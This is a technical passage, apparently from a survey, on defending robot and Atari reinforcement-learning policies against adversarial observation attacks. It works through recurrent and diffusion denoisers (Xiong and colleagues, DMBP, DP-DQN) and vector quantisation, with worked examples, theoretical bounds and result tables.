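Computing time is less of an obstacle. Hopper's control steps are 8,000 microseconds apart, and ACTI needed about 2 microseconds per step and PEDM about 220. DEXTER, which extracts many time-series features, needed about 18,000 and would be too slow for Hopper.

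None of the faults in the two 2026 papers is an optimised attack. Three of the four in the table (random noise, missing readings and a sudden shift in the readings) alter recorded observations after the run has finished, so the policy never acted on the altered versions. In a real attack, the policy's mistakes would also take the robot into unfamiliar states. The faults' sizes do not correspond to an ε either, so an AUROC of 0.98 for Ant can't be compared with a missed-attack rate of zero in Xiong and colleagues' results. The tests are better evidence of which signals are informative than of how many attacks a detector would miss.

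The fourth fault, a stuck actuator, changes the robot's movement while its observations remain accurate. A general fault detector should raise an alarm in this case, but if that alarm activated a denoiser, the denoiser would replace an accurate observation of a damaged robot with an estimate of normal movement.

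## Recovering the observation with a recurrent denoiser

After an alarm, the policy still has to act. A tipping hopper keeps moving, so the defence must estimate the true observation within the same control step. Xiong and colleagues do this with a second GRU-VAE, which has the same architecture and settings as the detector but different training data. The detector learns to reproduce clean observations, while the denoiser learns to recover them from altered ones.

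### From clean recordings to a working defence

The policy's weights stay fixed throughout the procedure:

1. Run the trained policy without an attack and store every observation.
2. Copy the recordings, and use the opposite and Q-function attacks to replace each observation o with an altered version ô.
3. Train the detector on the clean recordings.
4. Train the denoiser on both sets of recordings, always with the clean observation as the target.
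5. At run time, pass each new observation to the detector. If it raises no alarm, the policy receives the observation unchanged. If it raises one, the policy receives the denoiser's estimate.

The second step, augmentation, happens offline, while the robot is idle. It runs a separate search within the box of allowed changes for each stored observation. The searches are independent, so a computer can run many at once.

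In the earlier example, the policy is a = 4x − 3y, the true observation is (0.4, 0.2) and the attack budget is 0.1. The opposite attack may produce (0.5, 0.1), which raises the action to 1.7, and the Q-function attack produces (0.3, 0.3), which lowers it to 0.3. The denoiser receives (0.5, 0.1), (0.3, 0.3) and the unaltered (0.4, 0.2) as inputs, and must output (0.4, 0.2) for each. The unaltered input prepares it for false alarms, when it must leave a correct observation nearly unchanged.

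### How earlier observations help

The true observation could be anywhere within ε of a single altered one, but the denoiser's memory narrows the range. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) describes an exact version of this reasoning for a defender who knows ε and how the system can move. The defender keeps a set of possible true states. After each action, the defender finds all the states reachable from that set and discards any that lie more than ε from the new observation.

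Suppose x was between 0.38 and 0.42 one step ago and can change by at most 0.02 per step. It must now lie between 0.36 and 0.44. If the new reading is 0.5 and can be off by at most ε = 0.1, x must also lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Only values from 0.40 to 0.44 satisfy both. The midpoint, 0.42, is wrong by at most 0.02, while the reading could be wrong by 0.1.

Such sets are impractical to compute for observations with many coordinates, so Sun and Zheng approximate them with a recurrent network that keeps several weighted estimates of the state. The GRU denoiser has to learn something similar from examples, and it gives only one estimate. If two true observations fit the history equally well, a network trained to minimise squared error tends towards their average, which may match neither. Sun and Zheng note that Xiong and colleagues' defence does not explicitly represent this uncertainty. Sun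 and Zheng's agent compares actions across all its estimates and picks the one with the best worst-case value, but this requires training a new policy instead of protecting an existing one.

### The training loss

The denoiser maximises almost the same quantity as the detector:

L_den = E[log p(o | z, h_dec)] − D_KL(q(z | ō, h_enc) ‖ pr(z))

The encoder receives ō, which may be clean or altered, and compresses it into the code z. The first term measures how well the decoder predicts the clean observation o from that code and its own memory. As with the detector, maximising this term is equivalent to minimising the squared error. If the denoiser receives (0.5, 0.1) and returns (0.43, 0.18), the squared error is 0.03² + 0.02² = 0.0013, compared with 0.02 for the altered observation.

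The second term again penalises information in the code. This also helps the denoiser. Encoding details of the perturbation that do not help to predict o increases the penalty without improving the prediction, so training favours an encoder that drops them.

### A penalty on the action

Squared error weights every coordinate equally, but the policy does not, so an estimate with a lower squared error can change the action more. Suppose two estimates of the observation (0.4, 0.2) are both off by +0.03 in x. The first is also off by +0.04 in y, which gives a squared error of 0.0025 and changes the action by 4 × 0.03 − 3 × 0.04 = 0. The second is off by −0.03 in y, which gives a lower squared error of 0.0018 but changes the action by 4 × 0.03 + 3 × 0.03 = 0.21.

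Xiong and colleagues therefore describe an optional regulariser that works on actions. It treats the denoiser and the policy as one network, π_den(o) = π(den(o)), and measures how far an attack can move that network's output:

- for PPO, R = (π_den(ô) − π_den(o))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (π_den(ô) − π_den(o));
- for TD3, R = ‖π_den(ô) − π_den(o)‖₂.

The opposite attack maximises these distances, and here ô comes from an opposite attack on the combined network. The idea comes from the smoothness penalty that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, but that penalty changes the policy's weights. Here the gradient passes through the frozen policy and updates only the denoiser. This takes more computation than training on the altered recordings, which can be prepared once, because the attack has to be computed again as the denoiser changes.

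The regulariser cannot replace the reconstruction loss. A denoiser that always returned the same observation would make R zero, but the policy could not keep the robot upright. The paper gives the combined objective as L_den + R, but L_den as written should be maximised and R minimised, so the quantity to minimise must be −L_den + R. The paper does not give a weight for balancing the two terms or compare results with and without the regulariser, so it is unclear how much the regulariser contributes.

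### From a smaller error to a smaller loss of reward

In the example, an attack within the budget can move the action by up to 0.7. Suppose the denoiser's estimate is never wrong by more than 0.03 in either coordinate. The largest shift is then 4 × 0.03 + 3 × 0.03 = 0.21, so the action stays between 0.79 and 1.21 instead of between 0.3 and 1.7. With the earlier value function, Q = −(a − 1.5)², the largest loss of value falls from 1.19 to about 0.25.

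Xiong and colleagues prove a general version of this argument for policies whose actions follow a normal distribution with a fixed spread. The proof has five steps:

1. Start from the 2020 bound on lost value. If the policy acts on den(ô) instead of o, the loss is at most α times the largest total variation distance D_TV between the two action distributions.
2. Apply Pinsker's inequality, D_TV ≤ √(D_KL/2), which the smoothness penalty also uses.
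3. Write out the divergence for two normal distributions with centres μ and μ′ and the same covariance matrix Σ. It equals ½ (μ − μ′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − μ′), which is at most ‖μ − μ′‖₂² / (2σ²), where σ is the smallest standard deviation of any torque.
4. Assume that the policy is *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Then ‖μ − μ′‖₂ ≤ L ‖den(ô) − o‖₂.
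5. Combine the steps:

largest loss of value ≤ β × max ‖den(ô) − o‖₂, with β = αL/(2σ)

The maximum is over all observations and all allowed perturbations. The paper leaves two constants in β unspecified, and the version here supplies them for a shared covariance matrix. TD3's actions are deterministic, so the proof adds normally distributed noise to them. Reducing this noise makes σ smaller and β larger.

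The bound on the loss shrinks as the denoiser becomes more accurate, but β is far too large for the bound to guarantee a useful return. For a = 4x − 3y, L is √(4² + 3²) = 5. With σ = 0.5 and the earlier α of 19,802 (for γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1), β is about 99,000. An error of 0.03 in both coordinates has a Euclidean length of 0.042, so the bound on the loss is about 4,200, even though no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is informative only if the error is below about 0.001. Xiong and colleagues state that β does not depend on the policy, but L and σ are both properties of the policy, and a steeper policy has a larger β.

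The theorem also describes a simpler system than the real one, with no detector and every observation passing through the denoiser. In the real system, an altered observation that the detector misses reaches the policy with its full perturbation, up to 0.075 in each of Hopper's 11 coordinates. A worst-case bound has to allow for this even if it happens at only 1% of steps. The theorem's denoiser also maps a single observation to a single estimate, whereas the GRU's estimate depends on all its inputs so far in the episode, including earlier altered observations.

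Finally, the bound depends on the largest error, but Xiong and colleagues measured the mean. In Hopper, a mean absolute error of 0.03 could come from all 11 coordinates being off by 0.03, or from one being off by 0.33 and the other ten being exact.

### Returns with the defence

The evidence that the defence works in practice therefore comes from experiments. The next table shows each policy's return under attack, without and with the defence. The attacks were designed without knowledge of the defence, and the optimal attack's adversary was trained against the unprotected policy.

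| Policy | No attack | Opposite | Q-function | Optimal | Enchanting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,607 | 390 → 2,219 | 960 → 3,328 | 267 → 2,814 | 1,629 → 3,287 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,206 | 271 → 2,615 | 700 → 3,569 | 247 → 3,068 | 217 → 2,751 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 4,719 | 751 → 4,005 | 478 → 4,329 | 187 → 4,772 | 762 → 4,538 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,007 | 241 → 1,785 | 3,510 → 4,737 | −38 → 1,393 | 1,582 → 1,741 |
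| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 9,790 | 1,770 → 8,946 | 1,603 → 8,471 | 1,017 → 8,174 | 1,802 → 8,838 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 8,069 | 1,072 → 6,115 | 1,665 → 4,218 | 833 → 3,765 | 274 → 4,477 |
| Ant, TD3 | 5,805 | 603 → 3,516 | −46 → 2,137 | −893 → 2,809 | 522 → 4,729 |
| Ant, PPO | 5,698 | −351 → 5,404 | −157 → 1,042 | 558 → 4,574 | 196 → 5,497 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 5,531 | 431 → 4,849 | 454 → 4,042 | 585 → 5,130 | 420 → 5,125 |
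| Humanoid, PPO | 4,568 | 531 → 3,161 | 406 → 3,508 | 415 → 3,630 | 396 → 1,695 |

The defence raised the return in all 40 cases. On average across the table, the attacked policies kept 13% of their clean return without the defence and 75% with it. With the defence, they kept more than 90% in 14 cases.

In eight cases, however, the defended policy kept less than half of its clean return. The worst was the Ant PPO policy under the Q-function attack, which reached only 1,042, or 18% of its clean return. The Walker2d PPO policy reached 1,393 under the optimal attack, about what it would earn from 350 of 1,000 steps of normal walking. It did little better under the opposite and enchanting attacks, and the defence added only 159 points under the latter. The Humanoid PPO policy reached only 1,695 under the enchanting attack. These failures are not visible in the average, but an attacker who could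 try all four attacks would find them.

TD3 policies kept 81% of their clean return on average, and PPO policies kept 70%. The gap is widest on Walker2d, where the TD3 policy kept at least 85% under every attack. The denoiser's errors were about the same size for both Walker2d policies, so the PPO policy probably reacts more strongly to the errors that remain, which would mean a larger L in the bound. Xiong and colleagues did not measure how steep their policies are, so this explanation is untested.

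In three cases the defended policy under attack scored higher than the unprotected policy with no attack. The difference is tiny for Walker2d TD3, but the Hopper and Walker2d PPO policies scored 11% and 18% higher under the Q-function attack. Denoised observations may suit these policies better than true ones. The differences could also be due to chance, since the paper gives average returns without any measure of their variation.

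The attack's timing rule may also make the defence look more effective than it is. The attacker alters observations only when the value function predicts a low return. A defence that keeps the robot running well keeps the predicted return high, so the defended robots may have faced fewer attacked steps than the undefended ones. An attacker who altered every observation would remove this advantage.

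### Reconstruction errors and unfamiliar attacks

Xiong and colleagues also measured the mean absolute difference between the denoiser's estimates and the true observations. It ranged from 0.018 to 0.057.

| Policy | Budget | Opposite | Q-function | Optimal | Enchanting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 0.075 | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| Hopper, PPO | 0.075 | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
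| Walker2d, TD3 | 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.042 | 0.045 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 0.15 | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.043 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 0.15 | 0.057 | 0.041 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| Ant, TD3 | 0.15 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| Ant, PPO | 0.15 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.026 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 0.15 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.046 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 0.15 | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.050 |

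For Hopper, these errors are between a quarter and a half of the attack budget. Uniform random noise within a budget of 0.075 changes each coordinate by 0.0375 on average, about the same as the denoiser's error for the Hopper PPO policy under the enchanting attack. That policy still earned 2,751 of its usual 3,206 points, probably because the denoiser does not have to remove the whole perturbation. Like random noise, errors in directions other than the attacker's do much less harm.

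This would also explain why the average error predicts the return poorly. Ant has some of the smallest errors in the table and some of the worst defended returns. For the Ant PPO policy, the error was 0.024 under the Q-function attack and 0.026 under the enchanting attack, but the returns were 1,042 and 5,497. If 17 of the 111 coordinates are off by the full 0.15 and nearly all the others are exact, the mean error can be 0.024, and the harm depends on which 17 are wrong.

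The denoiser handled the optimal and enchanting attacks, which were not in its training data, almost as well as the two attacks it was trained on. Its average error was 0.038 on the new attacks and 0.036 on the trained ones, and the policies kept about 75% of their clean return in both cases. The difference was clearer for some policies, such as Hopper PPO, where the average error was 0.036 on the new attacks and 0.022 on the trained ones.

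The small rise in error suggests that the denoiser relies more on how healthy observations look and change over time than on the pattern of a particular attack. Gradient attacks often push coordinates to the edge of the box, so a network could have learned to recognise the typical pattern of an opposite attack and subtract ε in the right places, but it would then fail on perturbations with a different pattern. All four attacks share the same box and victim policy, so the test is weaker evidence of how the denoiser would handle larger budgets or sensor faults that do not come from an attack on the policy.

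### States that the clean recordings lack

Because errors compound, an attack can put the robot in states that don't occur in clean runs, and the denoiser has to work there too. The recordings cover a narrow range of states. Every clean trajectory has the full 1,000 observations, so if each trajectory is one episode, none of the hoppers, walkers, ants or humanoids in the data fell.

Some attacks drive the victim far from its normal behaviour. The adversaries that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2021 made the ant and the cheetah run backward, whereas earlier attacks had mostly made them stop. STAR, the 2025 attack by Zhang and colleagues, spreads out the states the victim visits to steer it into vulnerable ones.

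The defence could fail even with accurate sensors if the cheetah is already running backward. The detector and denoiser were both trained only on forward running, so the detector may flag the true observation and the denoiser may replace it with one that looks like forward running. The policy would then lack the information it needs to reverse the movement.

The same kind of mismatch arises in imitation learning, where a network learns to copy an expert's actions. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) consider a learner that errs with probability e in the situations the expert meets. Over T steps it can make up to T²e mistakes, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations where it makes more. With e = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the learner could make 1,000 mistakes, one at every step, whereas it would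 make only one if it kept the same error rate in the situations it actually met.

In their remedy, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert gives the correct action for every situation that comes up, and the learner is trained again with these examples added to the training data. The expected number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to T, provided that a single mistake is not too hard to recover from. A denoiser could be trained the same way in a simulator, where the true observation is always known. But collecting the data would require running the robot under attack, which offline augmentation is meant to avoid.

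The analogy is imperfect because the policy chooses the actions, not the denoiser. The policy learned by trial and error, so it has probably encountered many awkward positions and may be able to recover from them. If the denoiser works well from the first attacked step, the robot may never leave familiar states. The good returns in most of the table are consistent with this, but they show much less about what happens if the detector misses the start of an attack or the defence is switched on when the robot is already stumbling. Xiong and colleagues report no test that starts from such a position.

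Yang and Xu (2024) give some evidence in *DMBP* that the choice of recordings matters. They built a different kind of denoiser for policies trained entirely on recorded data, and compared recordings of expert runs with "medium-replay" recordings, which come from a policy that was still learning and include many poor runs. The table shows the share of the noise-free score that remained, averaged over five training algorithms, when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 disturbed the observations.

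| Task | Recordings | Without denoiser | With denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Expert | 5% | 39% |
| HalfCheetah | Medium-replay | 63% | 95% |
| Hopper | Expert | 23% | 41% |
| Hopper | Medium-replay | 39% | 91% |
| Walker2d | Expert | 80% | 95% |
| Walker2d | Medium-replay | 66% | 100% |

On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the denoised policies recovered far more of their score with the varied recordings. On Walker2d the choice made little difference. The comparison does not isolate the denoiser, because the policies learned from the same recordings, and the HalfCheetah policies trained on expert runs were much more fragile to begin with. The disturbance was also random noise, not an attack. (The expert policies still had higher noise-free scores, so training the policy itself on poorer runs is not an obvious improvement.)

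Sun and Zheng trained their recurrent state estimator without expert recordings, using runs in which the agent acted at random and a random attacker altered its observations. These runs cover many states that a skilled policy never visits. But a hopper acting at random soon falls, so the runs would rarely include the fast, steady hopping that the denoiser most often has to reconstruct. On a physical robot, random actions would also reintroduce the danger that offline sampling is meant to avoid.

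The policy's own training may already have produced a safer source of data. A policy trained by trial and error falls thousands of times while learning, and algorithms such as TD3 store those steps for reuse. A defender who kept them could add them to the healthy recordings and compute the attacks on both, without causing any more falls. This would not help with a policy that somebody else trained, such as the TD3 policies that Xiong and colleagues downloaded. The stored steps might also lack the right states, because falls during early training may look quite different from those of a trained policy under attack.

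## Denoising with diffusion models and other input transformations

The recurrent denoiser of Xiong and colleagues computes its estimate in a single pass and runs only when a detector raises an alarm. Several later defences instead use diffusion models, which remove noise in a series of small steps. The diffusion-based defences built so far have no detector and process every observation.

### How a diffusion model works

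A diffusion model learns to undo random noise. In training, a *forward process* takes a clean example x₀ and adds a little noise at each of K steps:

x_k = √(1 − β_k) × x_{k−1} + √β_k × ε

Here ε is fresh noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and β_k is a small number, fixed in advance, that sets how much noise enters at step k. Adding many small doses of normal noise is the same as adding one large dose, so training can jump straight to any step:

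x_k = √ᾱ_k × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_k) × ε, with ᾱ_k = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − β_k)

A network ε_θ receives x_k and the step number k, and learns to predict the noise ε by minimising ‖ε_θ(x_k, k) − ε‖². Suppose x₀ = 0.4, ᾱ_k = 0.99 and the noise is 1. Then x_k = 0.995 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.498. If the network predicts noise of 0.9, solving the same equation for x₀ gives (0.498 − 0.1 × 0.9)/0.995 = 0.41, close to the true 0.4.

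A single jump back like this is often inaccurate when there is a lot of noise. The *reverse process* therefore goes back one step at a time and makes a new prediction at each:

x_{k−1} = [x_k − β_k/√(1 − ᾱ_k) × ε_θ(x_k, k)] / √(1 − β_k) + √β̃_k × z

The last term adds a small amount of fresh noise z, with β̃_k = β_k (1 − ᾱ_{k−1})/(1 − ᾱ_k), which is zero at the final step. Because of this noise, repeated runs from the same starting point give different plausible answers, whereas the recurrent denoiser gives only one.

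An image generator starts the reverse process from pure noise, but a denoiser for observations can start partway through, treating the received observation as x_k. An attacker's perturbation is not Gaussian noise, so the process is not mathematically guaranteed to remove it. It may still do so if the network has learned what clean observations look like and moves unusual ones towards them.

### DMBP

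DMBP (Diffusion Model-Based Predictor), the denoiser that Yang and Xu built for policies trained on recorded data, is a diffusion model of this kind. At each control step t, it works as follows:

1. DMBP receives the possibly altered observation, the policy's last action and its own last four estimates of the true observation.
2. It scales the received observation by √ᾱ_k and treats the result as step k of the forward process.
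3. It runs the reverse process from step k to 0. The noise predictor sees the last action and the four earlier estimates at every step.
4. It does this 50 times in parallel and averages the results.
5. The policy acts on the average, which also joins the list of earlier estimates.

Averaging the samples prevents a single bad one from giving the policy a strange observation. But it also gives up the main advantage of random sampling, so DMBP has the same problem as the recurrent denoiser when quite different observations fit the evidence.

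DMBP needs much less noise than an image generator. With Yang and Xu's settings, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.01 after one step of the forward process, 0.05 after four, 0.10 after seven and 0.165 after all ten. Choosing the starting step k therefore means guessing the size of the perturbation. The denoiser removes too little if k is too low and may remove real detail if k is too high. Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* that the user has to set k by hand for each size and type of noise.

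Training the denoiser requires only clean recordings of observations and actions. The perturbations are random noise, so generating them requires neither the policy network nor a Q-function, unlike Xiong and colleagues' offline augmentation. Yang and Xu could therefore put one trained denoiser in front of several policies. Their published code trains each policy first and uses it only to check progress while training the denoiser.

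The derivation assumes that the first observation of each episode is correct, since DMBP needs a correct state to start from. An attacker who perturbs observations from the beginning would violate this assumption. Ada and colleagues report that DMBP performed poorly in their tests when they integrated it naively, because it relied on true initial states.

### Training on its own estimates

An ordinary conditional diffusion model would learn from recordings in which the four earlier observations are all true, but at run time it gets its own estimates instead. If one estimate is slightly off, the next prediction relies on an inaccurate history and can be worse. Errors can therefore accumulate in the denoiser even if the robot is moving perfectly well.

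Yang and Xu's remedy is to use the model's own outputs as the history during training. They take a short stretch of a recording, add noise to M consecutive observations and minimise

L = ‖ε_θ(s̃_t, a_{t−1}, true history) − ε_t‖² + sum over m from t+1 to t+M−1 of ‖ε_θ(s̃_m, a_{m−1}, estimated history) − ε_m‖²

Here s̃ is a noisy observation, a is an action and ε is the added noise. The notation omits the diffusion step because it is the same for every term. The first term is the usual loss. In the later terms, the model's estimates gradually replace the true observations in the history. For Hopper, M is 6. The first prediction uses four true observations, the second uses three true ones and one estimate, and the fifth and sixth use only estimates. To save time, training computes each estimate with a single jump back, as in the example with 0.498, instead of running the full reverse process.

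Yang and Xu call this loss *non-Markovian* because each term depends on a chain of earlier estimates. The idea resembles DAgger, which also trains a learner on the situations its own mistakes create. But DMBP trains on fixed recordings, so the model learns to handle errors in its earlier estimates only along the paths the robot originally took. The loss therefore doesn't train the model on states that an attack leads to but the recordings lack.

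Yang and Xu show that the extra terms matter in an ablation on Hopper's expert recordings, which they chose because errors accumulate there more readily than elsewhere. With the ordinary loss (M = 1), the protected policy got worse as the denoiser trained longer, especially under heavy noise. Perhaps the model was learning to rely more and more on a history that would not be accurate in use. Longer chains fixed the problem, with little further change beyond M = 6. In a sample run, the model trained with the ordinary loss drifted far from the true trajectory, while the one trained with M = 6 made occasional errors and recovered. M = 2 was enough for HalfCheetah, and M = 4 for Walker2d.

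### DMBP's results

The tests use D4RL, a standard collection of recorded runs, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Yang and Xu trained policies with five algorithms, including TD3+BC (a version of TD3 that stays close to the recorded actions) and RORL (which adds smoothness penalties to make the policy robust). Each result is an average over five saved versions of a policy, each run 20 times.

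Two of the disturbances were attacks. The maximum action-difference attack is a version of the opposite attack, and the minimum-Q attack looks for an observation that the Q-function gives a low value. Both pick the worst of 20 random perturbations, which is a far weaker search than following gradients. The table shows TD3+BC's scores without and with the denoiser.

| Recordings | Noise scale | No noise | Action-difference attack | Minimum-Q attack |
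|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 0.05 | 95.8 | 4.7 → 65.4 | 18.0 → 88.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 0.10 | 45.2 | 27.1 → 36.2 | 36.7 → 44.8 |
| Hopper, expert | 0.05 | 108.9 | 27.2 → 60.3 | 45.3 → 95.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 0.10 | 80.9 | 6.1 → 64.3 | 11.8 → 80.5 |
| Walker2d, expert | 0.10 | 110.7 | 19.9 → 69.7 | 91.9 → 105.5 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 0.15 | 84.7 | 8.8 → 70.8 | 21.7 → 76.4 |

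The best-known of these results is on Hopper's medium-replay recordings, where the denoiser raised the score under the action-difference attack from 6.1 to 64.3, compared with 80.9 without noise. Across all five algorithms and six sets of recordings, the average score was 88 without noise. The action-difference attack cut it to 26, and the denoiser raised it to 62. The minimum-Q attack cut it to 48, and the denoiser raised it to 70. The minimum-Q attack may be weaker because it evaluates the Q-function at the altered observation, so it searches for an observation that seems bad, which may not lead the policy to choose a bad action.

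DMBP raised the score in all 30 cases under the action-difference attack, though for one Hopper policy only from 36.8 to 37.1. Under the minimum-Q attack, it lowered the score in three cases. The largest loss was on Hopper's expert recordings, where RORL scored 79.8 without the denoiser and 59.4 with it. Scores there varied by 20 to 30 points between runs, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Still, a policy that already tolerates small errors has less to gain from a denoiser and can be hurt by the denoiser's errors. On Walker2d's medium-replay recordings, for example, RORL scored about 89 under random noise with or without the denoiser.

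Yang and Xu perturb raw observations, while Zhang and colleagues' budgets apply to rescaled ones, so the noise scales cannot be compared with those budgets. DMBP's score of 64.3 at a scale of 0.10 is also of little use for predicting how it would do at Xiong and colleagues' budget of 0.075, because the units of that budget are unclear.

DMBP can also fill in missing readings. At each reverse step, it sets the coordinates from working sensors to their true readings, with noise added to match that step, so the model generates only the missing ones. Yang and Xu hid one to five coordinates, out of 11 in Hopper and 17 in HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Policies trained on medium-replay recordings lost little performance. Filling in readings takes 100 diffusion steps instead of 10, and the defender has to know which sensors have failed. With a detector that identifies altered coordinates, the same method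 could be used against an attacker who controls only some of the sensors, though Yang and Xu did not test this.

### The cost of many small steps

With 50 parallel samples and up to 10 diffusion steps, DMBP evaluates its noise predictor up to 500 times per observation, or 62,500 times per second at Hopper's 125 control steps per second. A graphics processor can handle the 50 samples as one batch, but it has to run the diffusion steps in order, whereas a recurrent denoiser needs only one pass. Ten diffusion steps and the policy must fit into the 8 milliseconds available for each control step, which leaves less than 0.8 milliseconds per diffusion step. The network is small, so this may be possible on a good graphics card, but it looks doubtful on a modest processor inside a robot.

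In related systems, the number of diffusion steps greatly affects speed. *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a diffusion model that chooses actions in a single step and ran much faster than comparable models with 8 and 20 steps. Sun and Zheng measured the speed of a diffusion denoiser directly, in Atari games.

### DP-DQN

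The recurrent state estimator of Sun and Zheng handles observations with a few coordinates. DP-DQN, their version for images, keeps the cautious choice of action but uses diffusion in place of memory:

1. The agent receives an altered image. One variant adds a little random noise to it, to drown out the attacker's pattern.
2. A diffusion model, trained on images from 30 clean games, runs a few reverse steps and produces four cleaned images.
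3. The agent plays the move whose lowest Q-value across the four images is highest.

Suppose "up" has a value of 5 in one cleaned image and 1 in another, while "stay" has values of 3 and 2.5. The agent stays because the lowest value for "stay", 2.5, is higher than the lowest value for "up", 1. This comparison requires a list of moves, so DP-DQN suits games better than tasks with continuous torques. Sun and Zheng leave an extension to other policies for future work.

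Pixel attacks are relatively easy for a denoiser to handle because they produce images that could never occur in the game. For example, the white bar in Pong always has a brightness of 236 out of 255. An attack with a budget of 15/255 can change its pixels to anything between 221 and 251, and a model trained only on clean games can detect the change from one image. In the table, the attacker is PA-AD, which learns which way to push the agent. SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN are the DQN versions of the smoothness penalty and of WocaR.

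| Agent | Pong: clean | 3/255 | 15/255 | Freeway: clean | 3/255 | 15/255 | Frames per second, Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21 | −19 | −21 | 34 | 0 | 0 | – |
| SA-DQN | 21 | 18.7 | −20 | 30 | 9.5 | 0 | 502 |
| WocaR-DQN | 21 | 19.7 | −21 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 21.6 | 635 |
| DP-DQN, full | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.3 | 28.8 | 28.3 | 28.8 | 6.6 |
| DP-DQN, distilled | 20.8 | 20.0 | 18.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 28.9 | 93 |

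At the largest budget, the robustly trained agents' scores collapsed, while DP-DQN's barely fell. WocaR-DQN still scored 21.6 in Freeway, but an agent gets that score by always walking forward, whatever the screen shows. SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and DP-DQN had all trained for a budget of 1/255. Sun and Zheng conclude that their method does not depend on knowing the budget. This is true of the policy, but they did adjust the denoiser. The full version ran 10 reverse steps at the smaller budgets and 30 at the largest, and in Pong the distilled version used different settings for almost every attack and budget. They report that extra steps slow the method but do no other harm, so a defender could use the larger number.

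Speed is the main weakness. The full version runs at 6.6 frames per second on a desktop computer with a high-end graphics card. This is about 76 times slower than SA-DQN and too slow for real-time play, even for an agent that chooses a move only 15 times a second. *Progressive distillation* speeds it up by repeatedly training a new model to do in one step what the previous one did in two, which cuts 1,024 steps to as few as 8. The distilled version reached 93 frames per second, but its results in Pong were somewhat less stable. Training took 43 to 50 hours, about as long as for the robust alternatives, which took 38 and 50.

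An ablation tests the denoiser and the cautious policy separately. In Pong, under the PA-AD attack at 15/255, an ordinary DQN policy with the diffusion model filtering its input scored 18.8. The cautious policy without a denoiser scored −21, and the complete method scored 19.3. Nearly all of the protection in Pong therefore came from filtering the input to an unchanged policy, as Xiong and colleagues do for robots.

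The result was different in a small navigation task where the agent observes only its two coordinates. With the recurrent estimator under a strong gradient attack, estimation alone scored 46 and the complete method scored 176. A shifted pair of coordinates is usually another valid position, so no denoiser can identify it as false from the coordinates alone, and the true position remains somewhat uncertain. Robot joint angles and velocities lie between the two cases. Many combinations are physically implausible, but a change consistent with how the joints move together would look as valid as a shifted position.

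### Vector quantisation

Rounding off observations can remove small perturbations with much less computation. For a robot, a coarse grid suited to each coordinate may keep enough information if the policy learns with it from the start. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives each coordinate its own *codebook*, a list of 8 or 16 values in the robot tasks, and replaces every reading with the nearest value on the list.

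Suppose the codebook for x contains 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the attack budget is 0.1. When x is 0.4, the attacker can produce any reading from 0.3 to 0.5, but all of them round to 0.4, so the attack has no effect. When x is 0.5, the attacker can raise the reading to 0.6, which rounds to 0.7, while the unperturbed reading would round to 0.4. With the earlier policy a = 4x − 3y, this changes the action by 1.2, compared with 0.4 for the same attack without rounding. Quantisation therefore removes most small perturbations but magnifies those that cross a boundary. Using fewer codebook values reduces the number of boundaries but also makes the observations less precise. In Luu and colleagues' tests, 32 values gave little protection and too few reduced the clean return.

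They justify the method with a bound on lost value similar to the one for Xiong and colleagues' denoiser:

largest loss of value ≤ ζ × max ‖f₁(o) − f₂(ô)‖₂

Here ζ is a constant, f₁ is the function applied to clean observations, and f₂ is the function applied to altered ones. For a denoiser, f₁ is the identity and f₂(ô) is meant to be close to o. Quantisation uses the same function for both and is intended to make the two outputs equal. With quantisation, the bound compares the attacked policy with the same policy on clean, rounded observations, so it does not include any reward lost through rounding.

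Training updates the codebooks alongside the policy, moving each value towards the readings closest to it. This worked badly at first, because a policy early in training keeps falling over and so receives different readings from one that walks well. Luu and colleagues therefore made the codebooks adapt slowly while the policy's average Q-value was low and faster as it rose.

They tested the method with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored steps like TD3. Each score below is the policy's scaled return, averaged over a range of budgets and three disturbances: random noise, the opposite attack and a Q-function attack. A perfect score is 100.

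| Task | SAC | Evenly spaced values | Learned codebooks | Smoothness penalty | Penalty and codebooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 55.7 | 60.4 | 68.4 | 68.6 | 74.3 |
| Hopper | 46.1 | 54.1 | 56.2 | 73.5 | 75.3 |
| Ant | 44.8 | 44.7 | 53.2 | 63.1 | 67.2 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 96.5 | 97.3 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 98.8 |
| Inverted pendulum | 72.5 | 89.6 | 95.3 | 83.6 | 85.8 |

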